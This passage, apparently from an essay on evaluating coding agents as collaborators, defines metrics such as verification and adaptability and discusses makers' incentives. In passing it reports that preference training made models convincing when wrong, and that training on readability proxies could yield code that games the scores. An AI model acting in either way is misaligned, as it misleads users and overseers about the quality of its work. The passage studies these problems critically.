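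- verification, V = E[agreement(s_H, y*)], is how often the user's judgement of the work, s_H, agrees with the truth, y*;
- adaptability, A = E[Perf(Cᵏ) − Perf(C⁰)], is how much better the agent performs after k sessions than it did at the start.

Only adaptability can be computed today without people, by giving an agent a series of related tasks. Some researchers have done this with agents that store reusable skills, but they scored the agents on finished tasks, so the results can't show whether users had to repeat themselves less often. The other three measures need records of what real users meant, judged or changed, and Wang and colleagues say that current open-source tools don't supply these at scale.

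Small experiments can still estimate them. Wen and colleagues effectively measured verification when they compared people's judgements with the truth. On their programming task, V fell from about 69% to 54% after training. Tests that hide part of a known request, such as Ambig-SWE, could estimate task alignment, because the researchers have the complete request to compare with. The closest measure of steerability is Liu and colleagues' checklist, which records whether an agent obeyed a correction but doesn't compare everything it did with an ideal response.

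The formulas can also miss important differences. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by comparing the wording of the two specifications or their positions in a model's numerical representation of meaning. "Customers can cancel before dispatch" and "customers can cancel before delivery" differ by one word and would probably score as nearly identical, but the developer lost 40 minutes because of that difference.

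Verification (V) combines the agent's reliability and the user's skill in one number. If the user accepts all correct work, V = p + (1 − p)d, where p is the share of the agent's work that is correct and d is the share of errors the user detects. V is 0.95 for the old agent in the discount-bug example, where p = 0.5 and d = 0.9. It is also 0.95 when the agent is right 95% of the time and the user checks nothing. Reporting the detection rate separately would distinguish these two cases.

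Other signals can be computed without involving people, such as the length of a patch compared with a human one, or standard formulas for code complexity and readability. They take almost no compute and could be used in training now. However, they don't measure how well a reader understands the code, so a model trained to improve them might learn to write code that scores well but is no easier to understand.

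### Do makers have a reason to build such agents?

Makers advertise their models with scores the models earn working alone, and an agent that gives up some accuracy to be easier to check, or that stops to admit doubt, may look worse on the usual benchmarks. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should not improve capability first and leave this problem to product designers, because agents become good at what makers train them for. In their example, the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came from adding people's preferences to the training goal, and a better interface alone would not have produced it. However, training on people's preferences also taught Wen and colleagues' models to be convincing when they were wrong.

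Makers also earn money from people who keep using their products, and they can see when users abandon sessions or reject suggestions. Cursor therefore had good reason to make its tool interrupt less, regardless of the effect on its benchmark scores. This pressure is strongest for improvements that users notice at once, such as a visible plan or fewer unwanted suggestions. It is weak for making work easier to check and for honest reports of doubt, because their main benefit is keeping mistakes out of the live shop, which users may not notice. The developer may even rate an agent that tells her the refund is untested lower than one that says nothing, and she would rate them before she found out which had served her better.
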